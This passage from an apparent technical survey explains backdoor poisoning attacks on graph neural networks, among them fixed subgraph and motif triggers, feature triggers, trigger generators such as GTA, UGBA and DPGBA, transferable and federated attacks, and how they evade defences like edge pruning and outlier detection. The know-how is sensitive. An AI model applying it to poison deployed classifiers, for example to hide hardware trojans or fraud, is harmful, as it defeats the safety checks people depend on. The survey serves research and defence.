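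A defender might search for the trigger in the densest part of each graph. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a detector that was given the trigger's size. It found the trigger in 13% of the poisoned Bitcoin graphs, 5% of the Twitter graphs and 2% of the COLLAB graphs. Removing the subgraphs it flagged left the ASR at 71% or more and lowered clean accuracy to between 53% and 59%. Their own defence, randomized subsampling, helped against small triggers but much less against large ones.

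### Where to put the subgraph

Zhang and colleagues compared placing the trigger on random nodes, on the nodes with the most edges, on those with the fewest, and on the most densely linked group of nodes. On Bitcoin and COLLAB, the ASR stayed between 74% and 83% whichever nodes they chose. On Twitter, it was 82% for random nodes, 68% for those with the most edges, 55% for those with the fewest, and 28% for the densely linked group. A dense trigger changes little among nodes that already have many edges between them, which may explain the last result.

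Xu, Xue and Picek (2021), in *Explainability-based Backdoor Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*, used GNNExplainer to rank each graph's nodes by their importance to the model. GNNExplainer finds the small part of a graph that most influences a trained model's prediction. They then placed an Erdős–Rényi trigger on the most important, least important or random nodes.

| Dataset and model | Random nodes | Most important nodes | Least important nodes |
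|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity (molecules), GIN | 98.2% | 93.7% | 97.7% |
| Facebook activity, GIN | 100% | 95.4% | 100% |
| Mutagenicity (molecules), GraphSAGE | 79.7% | 73.6% | 82.2% |
| Facebook activity, GraphSAGE | 64.2% | 67.2% | 69.6% |

Placing the trigger on the most important nodes worked worst in three of the four cases. Xu and colleagues suggested that overwriting these nodes makes the original classes harder to tell apart, so the network has to use more of its capacity on the ordinary task and learns the trigger less well. The least important nodes did about as well as random ones on GIN and somewhat better on GraphSAGE, another GNN. They also expected a trigger in an unimportant place to be harder to detect, but they measured only ASR and clean accuracy. Unlike random placement, the method requires a trained model to determine which nodes are important.

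### Which subgraph to use

*Motif-Backdoor* (Zheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) studied the shape of the trigger. A motif is a small pattern of edges that occurs in a type of network more often than it would by chance. Zheng and colleagues counted how often each of the eight possible connected patterns of three or four nodes occurred in four datasets, and used each in turn as a trigger.

Patterns that were rare or absent in a dataset usually worked best as triggers. Five patterns, including the triangle, never occurred in NCI1, a collection of chemical compounds, and these had higher success rates than the three that did occur. An absent pattern gives the model a feature with no other meaning. A pattern typical of the target class can also work, because the model already associates it with that class. On DBLP_v1, a dataset of publication records, the best trigger against a graph convolutional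 network was a four-node pattern that occurred 33 times in the average target-class graph and 9 times in the average graph of the other class. Its attack success rate was 67%.

Zheng and colleagues turned this into a rule in which the attacker prefers a pattern absent from the data, then one more common in the target class than elsewhere, then one with more edges. Counting the patterns in 5% of the data gave much the same results as counting them in all of it.

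Zheng and colleagues also optimised the trigger's position, but in the opposite direction from Xu and colleagues. The attacker shortlists the nodes with the most edges, removes each one in turn and measures how much the output of a substitute model changes, then places the trigger on the nodes whose removal changes the output most. To train the substitute, the attacker needs the target model's confidence scores on many graphs, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that so many queries could expose the attack.

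Their comparison covered four datasets and three GNNs, with triggers of at most four nodes in 10% of the training data. The average ASR over the twelve combinations was 56% for an Erdős–Rényi trigger on random nodes, 77% for a selected motif on random nodes and 85% for a selected motif on selected nodes. Choosing the shape helped more than choosing the position. GTA, an early attack with a trained trigger generator, averaged 76%, so a fixed pattern could match a generated one in this comparison.

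The same experiments included the most-important-nodes attack of Xu and colleagues, which averaged 64%. It did better than random placement, whereas Xu and colleagues had found that it did worse. Trigger size is one possible reason. Xu and colleagues used triggers of about 6 nodes in the molecules and 19 in the Facebook graphs, enough to destroy much of what identifies a graph's class. A four-node trigger destroys less and may need an influential position to affect the output at all.

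A model trained with one pattern often responded to similar ones. On AIDS, another molecular dataset, a model trained with a triangle had an ASR of 84.1% with the triangle and 84.6% with a closed loop of four nodes. On PROTEINS, a dataset of protein structures, Zheng and colleagues trained a model with a different four-node pattern. Its ASR was 63% with that pattern and 72% with the complete four-node subgraph. This makes it difficult to disable a trigger by deleting a few edges, because the remaining edges may form another pattern that activates the backdoor.

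### Triggers in node features

In the same 2021 work, Xu and colleagues also proposed a trigger for node classification that alters only node features and leaves every edge unchanged. They tested it on Cora and on CiteSeer, another citation network whose features record words. The attacker sets 10% of a node's features to 1 and changes the node's label to the target class. In Cora, this means marking 143 of the 1,433 words as present.

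The model was a graph attention network (GAT), a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. With 15% of the labelled nodes poisoned, the ASR was 84–86% on Cora and 95–96% on CiteSeer. Whether the features were random, important or unimportant made little difference.

The attack does not change the adjacency matrix $A$, so node degrees, subgraph densities and motif counts, which depend only on $A$, also stay the same. A defender therefore cannot detect the attack by searching for unusual subgraphs or edges. The trigger appears only in the feature matrix $X$. It may be conspicuous there, since a paper with up to 143 extra words can look very different from the papers it cites, and defences that compare linked nodes can exploit this difference.

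In *Rethinking the Trigger-injecting Position in Graph Backdoor Attack*, Xu, Abad and Picek (2023) compared altering the most and least important node features. They ranked each node's features with GNNExplainer, altered 5% of them and poisoned 10% of the labelled nodes. Altering the least important features gave a higher ASR on both datasets and both models. On Cora with a graph convolutional network, the ASR was 98.7%, compared with 90.1% for the most important features. The gap was one or two percentage points in the other three combinations of dataset and model.

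To find out why, they ran GNNExplainer again on the backdoored models. When an attack on the most important features of a Cora node failed, the graph convolutional network always predicted the node's original class. The explanations suggested that the model was still using that class's feature pattern, which occupied the same positions as the trigger. A trigger placed on features that the model otherwise ignores does not conflict with this pattern.

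Later work extended feature triggers to graph classification. *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* (2025) argues that rewiring three or four nodes gives too weak a signal in a graph with hundreds or thousands of nodes. Its attack therefore adds an offset to selected features of the trigger nodes and leaves their edges unchanged, which also lowers the risk of detection.

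In other attacks, the trigger is a node that some graphs already contain. *A semantic backdoor attack against Graph Convolutional Networks* (2023) uses such nodes and reports high success rates on four datasets with less than 5% of the data poisoned. Because the trigger occurs naturally, it is hard to recognise as foreign, but innocent, unmodified graphs that contain it can also activate the backdoor.

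### Links that do not exist

In *Neighboring Backdoor Attacks on Graph Convolutional Network* (2022), the trigger is a single node with specially chosen features, and the model misclassifies any target node that the attacker connects to it. The reported ASR is almost 100% on two social networks and two citation networks. This is plausible because, under the layer formula of a graph convolutional network, a new neighbour with few edges can outweigh a node's own features.

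In link prediction, the attacker wants the model to predict an edge between two unconnected nodes. A recommendation system might then suggest a connection between two strangers. *Link-Backdoor* (2022) introduced such an attack. It combines several fake nodes with the two target nodes and uses the model's gradients to design the resulting subgraph. *Effective backdoor attack on graph neural networks in link prediction tasks* (Sun, Dai and Wu, 2024) simplified the attack by adding only one node and not using gradients.

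Their attacker starts with a node whose features are all 0 and sets the rarest features in the dataset to 1. In Cora, 1% of the features is about 14 rare words. He looks for pairs of unlinked nodes that have few features, so that the trigger's features stand out. He connects the trigger node to both nodes in each selected pair and records the pair as linked in the training data. At test time, he connects the trigger node to both nodes in any unlinked pair he chooses.

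The simplest model they attacked, a graph auto-encoder, computes a representation $z_i$ for each node with two graph convolutional layers and predicts an edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ with probability

$$p_{ij}=s\big(z_i^{\top}z_j\big),$$

where $s$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The probability is high if the two representations point in similar directions.

Sun and colleagues defined the poisoning rate as the number of poisoned pairs divided by the number of nodes, so 1% in Cora means 27 pairs. At this rate, the ASR on Cora was between 88% and 99% for four models. For *Link-Backdoor*, they quoted published results of 81% to 93% at a poisoning rate of 10%. The difference was much larger on Physics (34,493 nodes), where the ASR on the graph auto-encoder was 99.9%, compared with only 39% for the earlier attack. Performance on clean pairs changed by at most slightly more than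 one percentage point.

These numbers may overstate the effect of the poisoning. Connecting the same node to both ends of a pair gives them a common neighbour, which mixes the same features into both representations and can make them more alike. Even a model without a backdoor might then predict an edge. Sun and colleagues report success rates only for backdoored models, so the size of this effect is unknown. Five poisoned pairs in Cora were enough for an ASR of 95% on the graph auto-encoder, which is a reason for caution.

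The trigger is only one node, but its many edges also make it easier to notice. On Cora, 27 poisoned pairs can give it up to 54 edges, while the average node has four. On Physics, the same poisoning rate could give it 690.

### Changing no labels, or only labels

Like *BadNets*, the attacks above that alter labels leave poisoned samples with wrong labels, which someone who checks the training data may notice. A clean-label attacker avoids this by adding the trigger only to samples that already belong to the target class.

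*A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks* (2025) describes the earlier clean-label attack on graph classification as inserting a fixed Erdős–Rényi subgraph into target-class graphs. This trigger has structure but no information in its node features. The 2025 attack instead uses nodes that occur naturally in the training set as the trigger and leaves the graph's structure unchanged. *A clean-label graph backdoor attack method in node classification task* (2024) describes its attack as the first clean-label one for node classification.

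A GNN can learn to classify a target-class node from its own features and neighbours, without using the trigger. Turner and colleagues found the same difficulty with images. *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* tests whether stronger triggers solve this. It adapts three attacks with trained generators, GTA, UGBA and DPGBA, so that they poison only labelled nodes of the target class and change no labels. It also tests an Erdős–Rényi trigger, and all four attacks perform poorly.

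The paper explains this with what it calls the important rate, a measure of how much the trigger matters to the model's prediction. Under simplifying assumptions, such as that a node's features are independent, it proves that a trigger with a low important rate leads to poor clean-label performance. Its own attack therefore tries to make the model rely on the trigger during training, because a more elaborate trigger does not help if the model does not rely on it.

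*A Clean-graph Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks with Poisoned Label Only* (2024) describes the opposite approach, in which the attacker changes only labels and leaves all edges and features of the training graph as they are. The trigger therefore has to be something that some training nodes already have, such as a particular combination of feature values. If the attacker gives these nodes the target label, the model can learn to associate the combination with that label. The attacker can then activate the backdoor by giving another node the same combination.

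A label-only attack suits someone who can label data but not edit it, such as a contractor hired to label nodes. Searching the training data for inserted subgraphs or altered features would not detect the attack, but checking the labels could. Clean test nodes that happen to have the trigger combination would also activate the backdoor, so a common combination would lower clean accuracy.

### A backdoor in a circuit checker

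Chip designers can represent a digital circuit as a graph, with components as nodes and wires as edges, and use a GNN to check it for security problems such as hardware trojans, which are malicious circuits hidden in the design. A backdoored GNN can fail to report these trojans. *PoisonedGNN* (2023) claims the first backdoor attack on GNNs that process digital circuits. *Graph Neural Networks for Hardware Vulnerability Analysis* (2023) describes BadGNN, an attack that hides hardware trojans from a GNN through minor changes to the circuit, and reports a 100% success rate.

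An attacker has less freedom with a circuit than with a social network. Replacing the connections among random components, as Zhang and colleagues did with nodes, would usually stop the circuit from working, so a practical trigger has to be a small change that keeps it functional. A successful attack also has more concrete consequences, because a chip with an undetected trojan may go into production, and retraining the model would not remove the trojan from the chip.

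### Splitting the trigger among several parties

In federated learning, several parties, called clients, train a shared model without handing over their data. Each client trains a copy on its own data and sends the result to a server, which combines the copies into a global model. The server never sees the training graphs, so it cannot search them for triggers.

*More is Better (Mostly)* (2022) compares two backdoor attacks on federated learning for graph classification. In the distributed attack, each malicious client poisons its data with its own small subgraph. The attacker then activates the backdoor in the global model with a global trigger made up of all these subgraphs. In the centralised attack, one malicious client puts the complete global trigger into its own data. With four malicious clients, for example, each one's dataset in the distributed attack contains only one of four pieces,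 so inspecting any one dataset could not reveal the whole trigger.

For a fair comparison, both attacks have to use the same global trigger. This trigger grows with the number of malicious clients, so better results with more malicious clients may partly reflect the larger trigger. In their survey, Yang and colleagues list other factors, including how the data is distributed among clients and where each client places its subgraph. *Bkd-FedGNN* (2023), a benchmark for these attacks, varies the trigger from 3 to 10 nodes in node classification and from 10% to 50% of a graph's nodes in graph classification. It also varies when the attack begins, from the start of training to halfway through.

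More recent work replaces the fixed pieces with learned ones. In *Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses* (2024), the attacker trains a component that selects the position and shape of the trigger for each graph. Among triggers of three to five nodes, larger ones were more effective. When the attacker also learned the position, the triggers had fewer than five edges on average. The backdoor persisted after further training on clean data. The paper suggests that the model may memorise the combined effect of the separate pieces during federated training, even though no client trained on all of them together.

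## Graph triggers generated for each target

A trigger generator is a neural network that produces a separate trigger for each graph or node that the attacker wants the model to misclassify. Most attacks that use trigger generators target node classification, where the attacker adds a few fake nodes to a large graph and links them to an existing node. In a social network, these could be fake accounts that follow a real user.

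The fixed subgraph that Zhang and colleagues used for graph classification works poorly for node classification. In *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested two versions of it on OGB-arxiv, a citation network of 169,343 papers in 40 classes. One version copied its node features from real papers, and the other drew them from a normal distribution fitted to the real features. With three-node triggers attached to 80 training nodes, both versions had an attack success rate (ASR) below 0.1%. Their ASRs rose to 76% and 86% with 2,400 poisoned nodes, which required adding 7,200 fake nodes. In a second set of results for the same setting, the ASRs were 61% and 71%.

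A random subgraph is also conspicuous. Linked papers usually have similar features, but a fixed trigger isn't matched to the paper it is attached to. When Dai and colleagues deleted the 10% of edges that joined the least similar nodes, the ASR fell from 61% to 9% for one version and from 71% to 31% for the other. Clean accuracy fell by only about one percentage point.

### GTA and the two-level optimisation

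Xi and colleagues' 2021 Graph Trojaning Attack (GTA) replaced the fixed subgraph with a generator. Given a graph or node, the generator outputs the edges and node features of a trigger for it.

Training the generator is difficult because the best trigger depends on the model, while the model depends on the triggers in its training data. The attacker therefore trains a surrogate, a GNN of his own that stands in for the victim's, together with the generator. For a node $v$ with features $x_v$, let $C_v$ be the neighbourhood that the GNN reads when it classifies $v$. Let $g_\phi$ be the generator with weights $\phi$, and let $a(C_v,g_\phi(x_v))$ be the same neighbourhood with the trigger attached. In the notation of Dai and colleagues, slightly adapted, the problem for node classification is

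$$\min_{\phi}\;\sum_{v\in V}\mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta^{*}}(a(C_v,g_\phi(x_v))),\,y_t\big)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{v\in V_L}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(C_v),\,y_v\big)+\sum_{v\in V_P}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(a(C_v,g_\phi(x_v))),\,y_t\big).$$

The lower level trains the surrogate $f_\theta$ on the clean labelled nodes $V_L$ and the poisoned nodes $V_P$, using the usual two-part backdoor loss. The victim will minimise the same loss with a different model. The upper level adjusts the generator so that its triggers make the trained surrogate output the target class. The upper-level loss sums over all nodes $V$, so the generator also has to work on nodes that the attacker did not poison.

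Solving this exactly would require retraining the surrogate after every change to the generator. Dai and colleagues instead alternate between updating the surrogate for a few steps with the generator fixed and updating the generator for one step with the surrogate fixed. This takes much less computation, but it is an approximation because the generator's update ignores how new triggers will affect the surrogate's later training.

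Yang, De Vel and colleagues (2022) describe the original version of GTA in *Transferable Graph Backdoor Attack*. The attacker starts from a GNN trained on clean data and compares representations instead of labels. One part of the loss keeps the backdoored GNN's representations of clean graphs close to those of the original GNN. The other moves the representations of triggered graphs towards those of clean graphs in the target class. The attacker supplies the finished GNN and controls its weights, but does not need to know what classifier the victim will add to it.

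Later comparisons usually test GTA with a weaker attacker, who trains the generator against a surrogate model and can only poison the victim's data. Dai and colleagues tested GTA this way on four networks, using three-node triggers and poisoning 10 nodes in Cora, 40 in Pubmed, 80 in Flickr and 160 in OGB-arxiv. Pubmed is a citation network of 19,717 papers, and Flickr links 89,250 images that share properties. Averaged over three GNN architectures, GTA's ASR was 90% on Cora, 87% on Pubmed, 89% on Flickr and 75% on OGB-arxiv, compared with 43%, 32%, 0% and 11% for the better of the two fixed subgraphs. GTA changed clean accuracy by less than one percentage point on every network.

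But GTA's triggers were no harder to remove. On OGB-arxiv with 2,400 poisoned nodes, deleting edges between dissimilar nodes cut its ASR from 95% to 1.4%, lower than for either fixed subgraph. This can happen because the optimisation above rewards the generator only for producing the target class, so its triggers can have features unlike those of any nearby node.

### UGBA: fewer poisoned nodes and more similar triggers

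Dai and colleagues designed UGBA (Unnoticeable Graph Backdoor Attack) to need fewer poisoned nodes and to keep working when a defender deletes edges between dissimilar nodes. The attacker has the training data but does not know the victim model's architecture and cannot see the test nodes, which join the graph only after training, like new users of a social network.

GTA picks the nodes to poison at random, so several of them may be near-duplicates that teach the model the same thing. UGBA chooses typical nodes of different kinds. The attacker trains a graph convolutional network on the clean labels and uses it to compute a representation $h_v$ of each node. Within each class other than the target, he groups the unlabelled nodes into clusters with k-means and gives each node the score

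$$m(v)=\|h_v-h_c\|_2+\lambda\,\deg(v),$$

where $h_c$ is the centre of the node's cluster and $\deg(v)$ is its number of edges. A node near the centre is typical of its cluster. The second term counts against nodes with many edges, because a false label on such a node would also affect many neighbours and could visibly lower clean accuracy. Nodes with low scores fit this purpose, although the paper's text speaks of selecting the highest. With a budget of 160 nodes in OGB-arxiv and 39 classes to cover, the attacker can poison about four nodes per class.

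The generator is a small network that takes only the target node's features as input and outputs the trigger nodes' features and the edges between them. An edge either exists or doesn't, so the attacker rounds the generator's edge values to 0 or 1 when building the trigger, but uses the unrounded values to compute gradients during training. Surrogate gradients handle the same kind of hard threshold in spiking neurons.

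To keep the trigger similar to its surroundings, Dai and colleagues added a term to the generator's loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_c=\sum_{v\in V}\;\sum_{(j,k)\in E_v}\max\big(0,\;T-\mathrm{sim}(x_j,x_k)\big).$$

Here $E_v$ contains the edges inside the trigger for node $v$ and the edge that attaches the trigger to $v$. The function $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity of two feature vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. With a threshold $T$ of 0.8, an edge with similarity 0.5 adds 0.3 to the loss, while an edge with similarity 0.9 adds nothing. The attacker minimises the upper-level loss plus $\beta\mathcal{L}_c$, where $\beta$ weights the similarity loss, and trains the surrogate as before.

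A trigger that is similar to its target node can still carry a strong signal. A feature vector of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the target node has a perpendicular component of length 0.6, since $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$. The generator can set the direction of that component.

With the same budgets of 10 to 160 nodes, less than 0.4% of each network, UGBA had an ASR of 97% on Cora, 92% on Pubmed, 97% on Flickr and 97% on OGB-arxiv. When Dai and colleagues deleted dissimilar edges, UGBA's ASR was 99%, 93%, 90% and 93%, while GTA's fell to 18% and 28% on the two small networks and almost zero on the two large ones. Some of GTA's successes on the small networks may be nodes that the model would assign to the target class without a trigger. Compared with an unpoisoned model, UGBA lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points, from 65.5% to 64.1% on OGB-arxiv.

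Dai and colleagues also removed each part of the attack in turn. Without the similarity term, the ASR dropped sharply once a defender deleted edges between dissimilar nodes and discarded those nodes' labels. When they chose nodes at random, the ASR was lower and varied more between runs. The similarity term therefore protects the trigger from deletion, and selecting the nodes makes better use of a small budget.

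Two earlier attacks add nodes to the graph only at test time and leave the training data alone, so comparing them with UGBA shows how much the poisoning contributes. Against GNNGuard, a GNN built to resist manipulated edges, the earlier attacks succeeded on about 42% of the target nodes in OGB-arxiv, compared with 97% for UGBA. They also have to search for suitable nodes and edges for the targets under attack, whereas a trained generator only has to run once per target.

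Dai and colleagues argue that this attacker is realistic because he never edits existing nodes. Creating fake accounts that link to a user is easier than changing the links between other people's accounts. Services that detect malicious users also get many of their labels from user reports, so an attacker could add false labels by filing false reports.

### DPGBA: triggers that are not outliers

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two feature vectors and ignores their lengths. A trigger node whose features are ten times those of its target has a similarity of 1, the highest possible value, but may be unlike every real node in the network. A defender who searches for such outliers could find it even though every edge passes the similarity test.

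*Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* (2024) introduced DPGBA, an attack designed to evade outlier detection. It trains the trigger generator alongside a second network, a discriminator, which learns to distinguish the features of trigger nodes from those of real nodes. The generator learns to produce features that the discriminator classifies as real. If training succeeds, the trigger's features follow the same distribution as the rest of the data, so an outlier detector has little to detect. This could matter for fraud detection in transaction networks, where an attacker would use the trigger to disguise illegal transactions.

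An inconspicuous trigger may also be harder for the victim's model to learn, because ordinary nodes have similar features. DPGBA therefore includes components that help the model learn the trigger. The attacker can access part of the training data but does not know the architecture of the victim's model.

Liu and Li (2025), in *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers*, re-ran DPGBA and the earlier attacks. On Pubmed with a graph attention network, DPGBA had an ASR of 92.6% and a clean accuracy of 85.1%, almost the same as UGBA's 92.5% and 85.2%. GTA had an ASR of 88.1% and a clean accuracy of 84.9%, the same accuracy as the unpoisoned model. Without a defense, DPGBA therefore has no clear advantage over UGBA.

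DPGBA's advantage should appear under outlier detection, but the evidence from these tests is mixed. Averaged over several ways of training the victim's model, outlier detection cut UGBA's ASR on OGB-arxiv from 70% to 55% and DPGBA's from 73% to 66%. On Pubmed it hardly affected either attack. On Facebook, a network of 22,470 pages in four categories, UGBA had an ASR of 73% under this defence and DPGBA only 53%. Liu and Li describe the defence in their main text as detecting anomalies in the data's distribution, but in their appendix as deleting dissimilar edges and discarding labels. If they ran the version in the appendix, these figures do not test DPGBA's central claim.

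### Realistic limits on feature changes

UGBA's generator rounds a trigger's edges to 0 or 1 but not its features, so a trigger can resemble its neighbours and still contain impossible values. In Cora, for example, each feature is 1 if a particular word occurs in a paper and 0 if it doesn't, but a trigger node could have a feature value of 0.37.

*Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* addresses this with an attack called ABARC, which changes the features of existing nodes instead of attaching new ones. Every change must keep the graph or node similar to its original version, keep each feature within the range found in the data, and preserve the feature's type, so a feature that is always a whole number stays one. The attacker can read and modify a sample of the training data but does not know the victim model's architecture.

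For graph classification, the attack starts from a condition on the representation of the whole graph. Let $h_{G}$ be that representation and $h_{G,\text{trigger}}$ the representation with the trigger. The attack should succeed if

$$\|h_{G,\text{trigger}}-h_{G}\|>\delta$$

for some threshold $\delta$. Message passing and the readout both dilute a change to a few nodes. The attacker can compensate with large changes to a few nodes or smaller changes to many. If the readout takes an average over 100 nodes, for example, changing 3 node representations by 1 shifts the result by at most 0.03, and so does changing 30 of them by 0.1. The smaller changes are easier to keep within the normal range, but they affect more of the graph.

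ABARC picks the trigger nodes at random, and their number depends on the size of the graph. It then computes the feature changes for each graph separately, so the trigger can differ between graphs. For node classification, it ranks the target node's features by importance and modifies some of them. Ordinary neighbours can dilute these changes, so the attack also deletes some of the target's edges.

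The reported attack success rate stays above 94% under randomized smoothing, a defence that classifies many randomly altered copies of the input. The rate is more than 7 percentage points higher than that of earlier attacks, and clean accuracy falls only slightly.

ABARC objects that GTA and UGBA make a large change, attaching several new edges to attack a single node. Which kind of attack is more realistic depends on what the attacker controls. Someone who supplies a molecule dataset can change any value in it. In a social network, attaching fake accounts is usually easier.

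### Triggers for an unknown architecture

A generator trained against one model may produce triggers that work poorly on another. Yang, De Vel and colleagues addressed this in 2022 with TRAP, a Transferable Graph Backdoor Attack on graph classification. The attacker can poison 5% of the data but does not know the architecture or weights of the victim's model. The trigger is a set of added and deleted edges, chosen separately for each graph, with no new nodes.

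The attacker first trains a graph convolutional network on clean graphs as a surrogate. He then takes a graph from outside the target class, gives it the target label and computes how the surrogate's loss would change if each entry of the adjacency matrix changed. With $\nabla_{uv}$ for the slope of the loss at the entry for nodes $u$ and $v$, each pair has the score

$$S_{uv}=\nabla_{uv}\,(2A_{uv}-1).$$

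If an edge exists, $A_{uv}=1$ and the score is $\nabla_{uv}$. Deleting the edge lowers the entry by 1, so a positive slope means the deletion lowers the loss. If there is no edge, the score is $-\nabla_{uv}$, and a negative slope means adding one lowers the loss. In both cases the score estimates how much the change would help the attacker, who changes the $M$ pairs with the highest scores. Yang, De Vel and colleagues used $M=5$. To activate the backdoor later, the attacker chooses which edges to change in a new graph in the same way.

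Tests of TRAP used datasets of molecules (FRANKENSTEIN), proteins (PROTEINS), fingerprints in graph form (Fingerprint) and Windows programs (WinMal), where each graph shows a program's calls to system functions. When the victim model, like the surrogate, was a graph convolutional network, TRAP's attack success rate (ASR) was between 72% and 96%, while GTA's ranged from 12% on WinMal to 94% on FRANKENSTEIN. On three architectures that differed from the surrogate's, the average ASR over the four datasets was 73% for TRAP, 58% for GTA and 51% for a fixed subgraph. TRAP lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points in these tests.

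GTA was more sensitive to the size of the victim's model. When the victim's layers were twice as wide as the surrogate's, GTA averaged 45% over all four architectures, while TRAP still averaged 73%.

A model can learn a trigger that has no fixed shape. Yang, De Vel and colleagues suggest that this is possible because the changed edges redirect message passing so that the graph's representation moves towards the target class. The altered graphs then have a common effect inside the network, even if the changed edges have nothing in common. Different GNNs pass messages in broadly similar ways, which would explain why the effect carries over from one GNN to another.

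The results are also harder to interpret because the attacker chooses edges that push a cleanly trained surrogate towards the target class, so the altered graph might fool an unpoisoned model too. In that case it is an adversarial example, and part of the ASR does not come from a backdoor. Yang, De Vel and colleagues compare the altered graphs to adversarial examples but do not report the ASR of an unpoisoned model. This control would be especially useful because unpoisoned models already made many errors, with an accuracy of only 59–67% on FRANKENSTEIN.

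The test sets were also small. Half of the triggered graphs went into training and half into testing, so PROTEINS provided at most 56 test graphs, and a single graph could change the ASR by about two percentage points. The trigger is more noticeable in smaller graphs. Changing five edges barely alters the average WinMal graph, which has 1,849 edges, but the average Fingerprint graph has fewer than eight. With only one edge changed, the ASR on Fingerprint was roughly 25–45%.

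### Triggers for an unknown training method

The attacks described so far assume supervised learning, in which the victim trains a GNN on labeled data. Two alternatives need fewer labels. In contrastive learning, the GNN first learns without labels to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same data. The user then trains a classifier on these representations. In prompt-based learning, the user keeps the weights of an already trained GNN fixed and trains only a small classifier and a "prompt", which is a set of extra vectors or nodes added to the input.

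Liu and Li found that existing triggers carry over poorly from supervised models to prompt-based and contrastive ones. They prepared each attack against a supervised graph convolutional network and used it to poison the Pubmed dataset. GTA, UGBA and DPGBA succeeded on about 90% of nodes in a supervised model, but on only 21%, 38% and 20% in a model trained with GraphPrompt, a prompt-based method. With GRACE, a contrastive method, GTA succeeded on just 32% of nodes, and the model's clean accuracy was 62%.

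Their own attack, CP-GBA (Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attack), replaces the generator with a set of prepared triggers from which the attacker picks one for each target. The attacker has part of the training data and knows neither the victim's architecture nor the training method. He builds the set from real data:

1. He collects many small subgraphs around nodes that belong to the target class.
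2. He computes a representation of each subgraph with a GNN trained on clean data and groups the subgraphs with k-means.
3. He keeps the most representative subgraphs as the initial triggers.

To attack a node $v$, he compares it with every trigger in the set. If trigger $t$ has $n$ nodes, its score is the average cosine similarity

$$\text{score}(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\in t}\frac{h_v\cdot h_j}{\|h_v\|\,\|h_j\|},$$

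and he attaches the trigger with the highest score. In Liu and Li's example from Facebook, each trigger is a group of five fake pages. After a suitable group follows a company's page, the backdoored model classifies the page as a government one.

The attacker improves the triggers with a two-level optimisation like GTA's, but uses a prompt-based surrogate in which the GNN's weights stay fixed. At the lower level, he trains the prompt and the classifier on clean and poisoned nodes. At the upper level, he changes the triggers so that more nodes are classified as the target class, and he adds a similarity term like UGBA's. Prompts have to make a fixed GNN useful for new tasks, and Liu and Li expect triggers trained alongside them to carry over in the same way.

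They support this with a theorem stating that, for any graph, some modified version causes the fixed GNN to output the ideal representation for the task. The theorem does not show that the optimisation finds this version, or that the same trigger works in a different model, so the case for CP-GBA depends on the experiments.

The following table gives Liu and Li's results without any defence. Each cell shows the ASR and then the clean accuracy, averaged over supervised, contrastive and prompt-based models.

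| Network | Unpoisoned model | Fixed subgraph | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA | CP-GBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | – / 61% | 50% / 57% | 50% / 57% | 63% / 59% | 44% / 60% | 96% / 64% |
| Pubmed | – / 71% | 62% / 46% | 68% / 49% | 70% / 73% | 67% / 72% | 96% / 71% |
| Facebook | – / 68% | 22% / 70% | 41% / 67% | 65% / 67% | 48% / 66% | 94% / 68% |
| OGB-arxiv | – / 47% | 19% / 44% | 24% / 45% | 70% / 46% | 73% / 48% | 92% / 48% |

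CP-GBA has the highest ASR on every network, and common defences hardly change it. Under RIGBD, which finds triggers by randomly removing edges, CP-GBA's ASR was still between 88% and 91%, while UGBA's was between 21% and 47%. Triggers larger than five nodes brought little improvement on Cora. A set of 20 triggers worked about as well as one of 100. Liu and Li do not state how many nodes they poisoned, so the attack's budget can't be compared with UGBA's 10 to 160 nodes.

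The average ASRs of the fixed subgraph and GTA on Pubmed are misleadingly high because they include contrastive models with an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of only 20%. A broken model that assigned every node to the target class would produce this pattern. Without the contrastive models, the average ASR falls from 62% to about 43% for the fixed subgraph and from 68% to about 52% for GTA.

The older attacks also did worse in Liu and Li's tests than in Dai and colleagues' tests, even on supervised models. With dissimilar edges deleted, UGBA's ASR was 69% on Cora and 60% on OGB-arxiv, compared with 99% and 93% in the original experiments. Liu and Li tested more architectures, including two built to resist attacks, which may explain part of the difference. CP-GBA reached 97% and 87% under the same conditions, so the unfamiliar training methods can't fully explain its lead.

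It is less clear how much of that lead comes from training with prompts. When Liu and Li trained the triggers with supervised surrogates instead, the ASR on Cora was still 81–84%. It was 90–92% with contrastive surrogates and 74–96% with prompt-based ones. But the clean accuracies reported with these figures differ widely, and in each case they match the surrogate's own training method. The comparison may therefore measure success on models of the same kind as the surrogate, rather than how well the triggers transfer to other kinds.

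The prompt-based results are also the least relevant to practice, because few people would deploy models that are wrong so often. Even without poisoning, these models classified only about 30% of Cora's nodes and 28% of OGB-arxiv's correctly. Both the attacker's surrogate and the victim's prompt-based models started from GNNs trained on Cora, which may have helped the triggers carry over. The contrastive models had much better clean accuracy, about 74% on Cora and 84% on Pubmed, and CP-GBA still had an ASR above 90% on them. This is stronger evidence that its triggers work on models trained in a way the attacker did not anticipate.

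## Image defences applied to graphs

Xi, Pang and colleagues, who introduced GTA in *Graph Backdoor* (2020), tested a graph version of Neural Cleanse against the attack, and the defence missed the backdoor. The case against using STRIP, Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures and Fine-Pruning on graphs rests mostly on argument rather than experiments. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many random variations of an input and takes a majority vote, is easier to adapt to graphs, but its mathematical guarantee covers only very small triggers.

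### Neural Cleanse

The mask that Neural Cleanse searches for has one value per pixel, but a graph's nodes have no fixed positions. The search also adjusts the mask gradually, whereas an edge either exists or doesn't.

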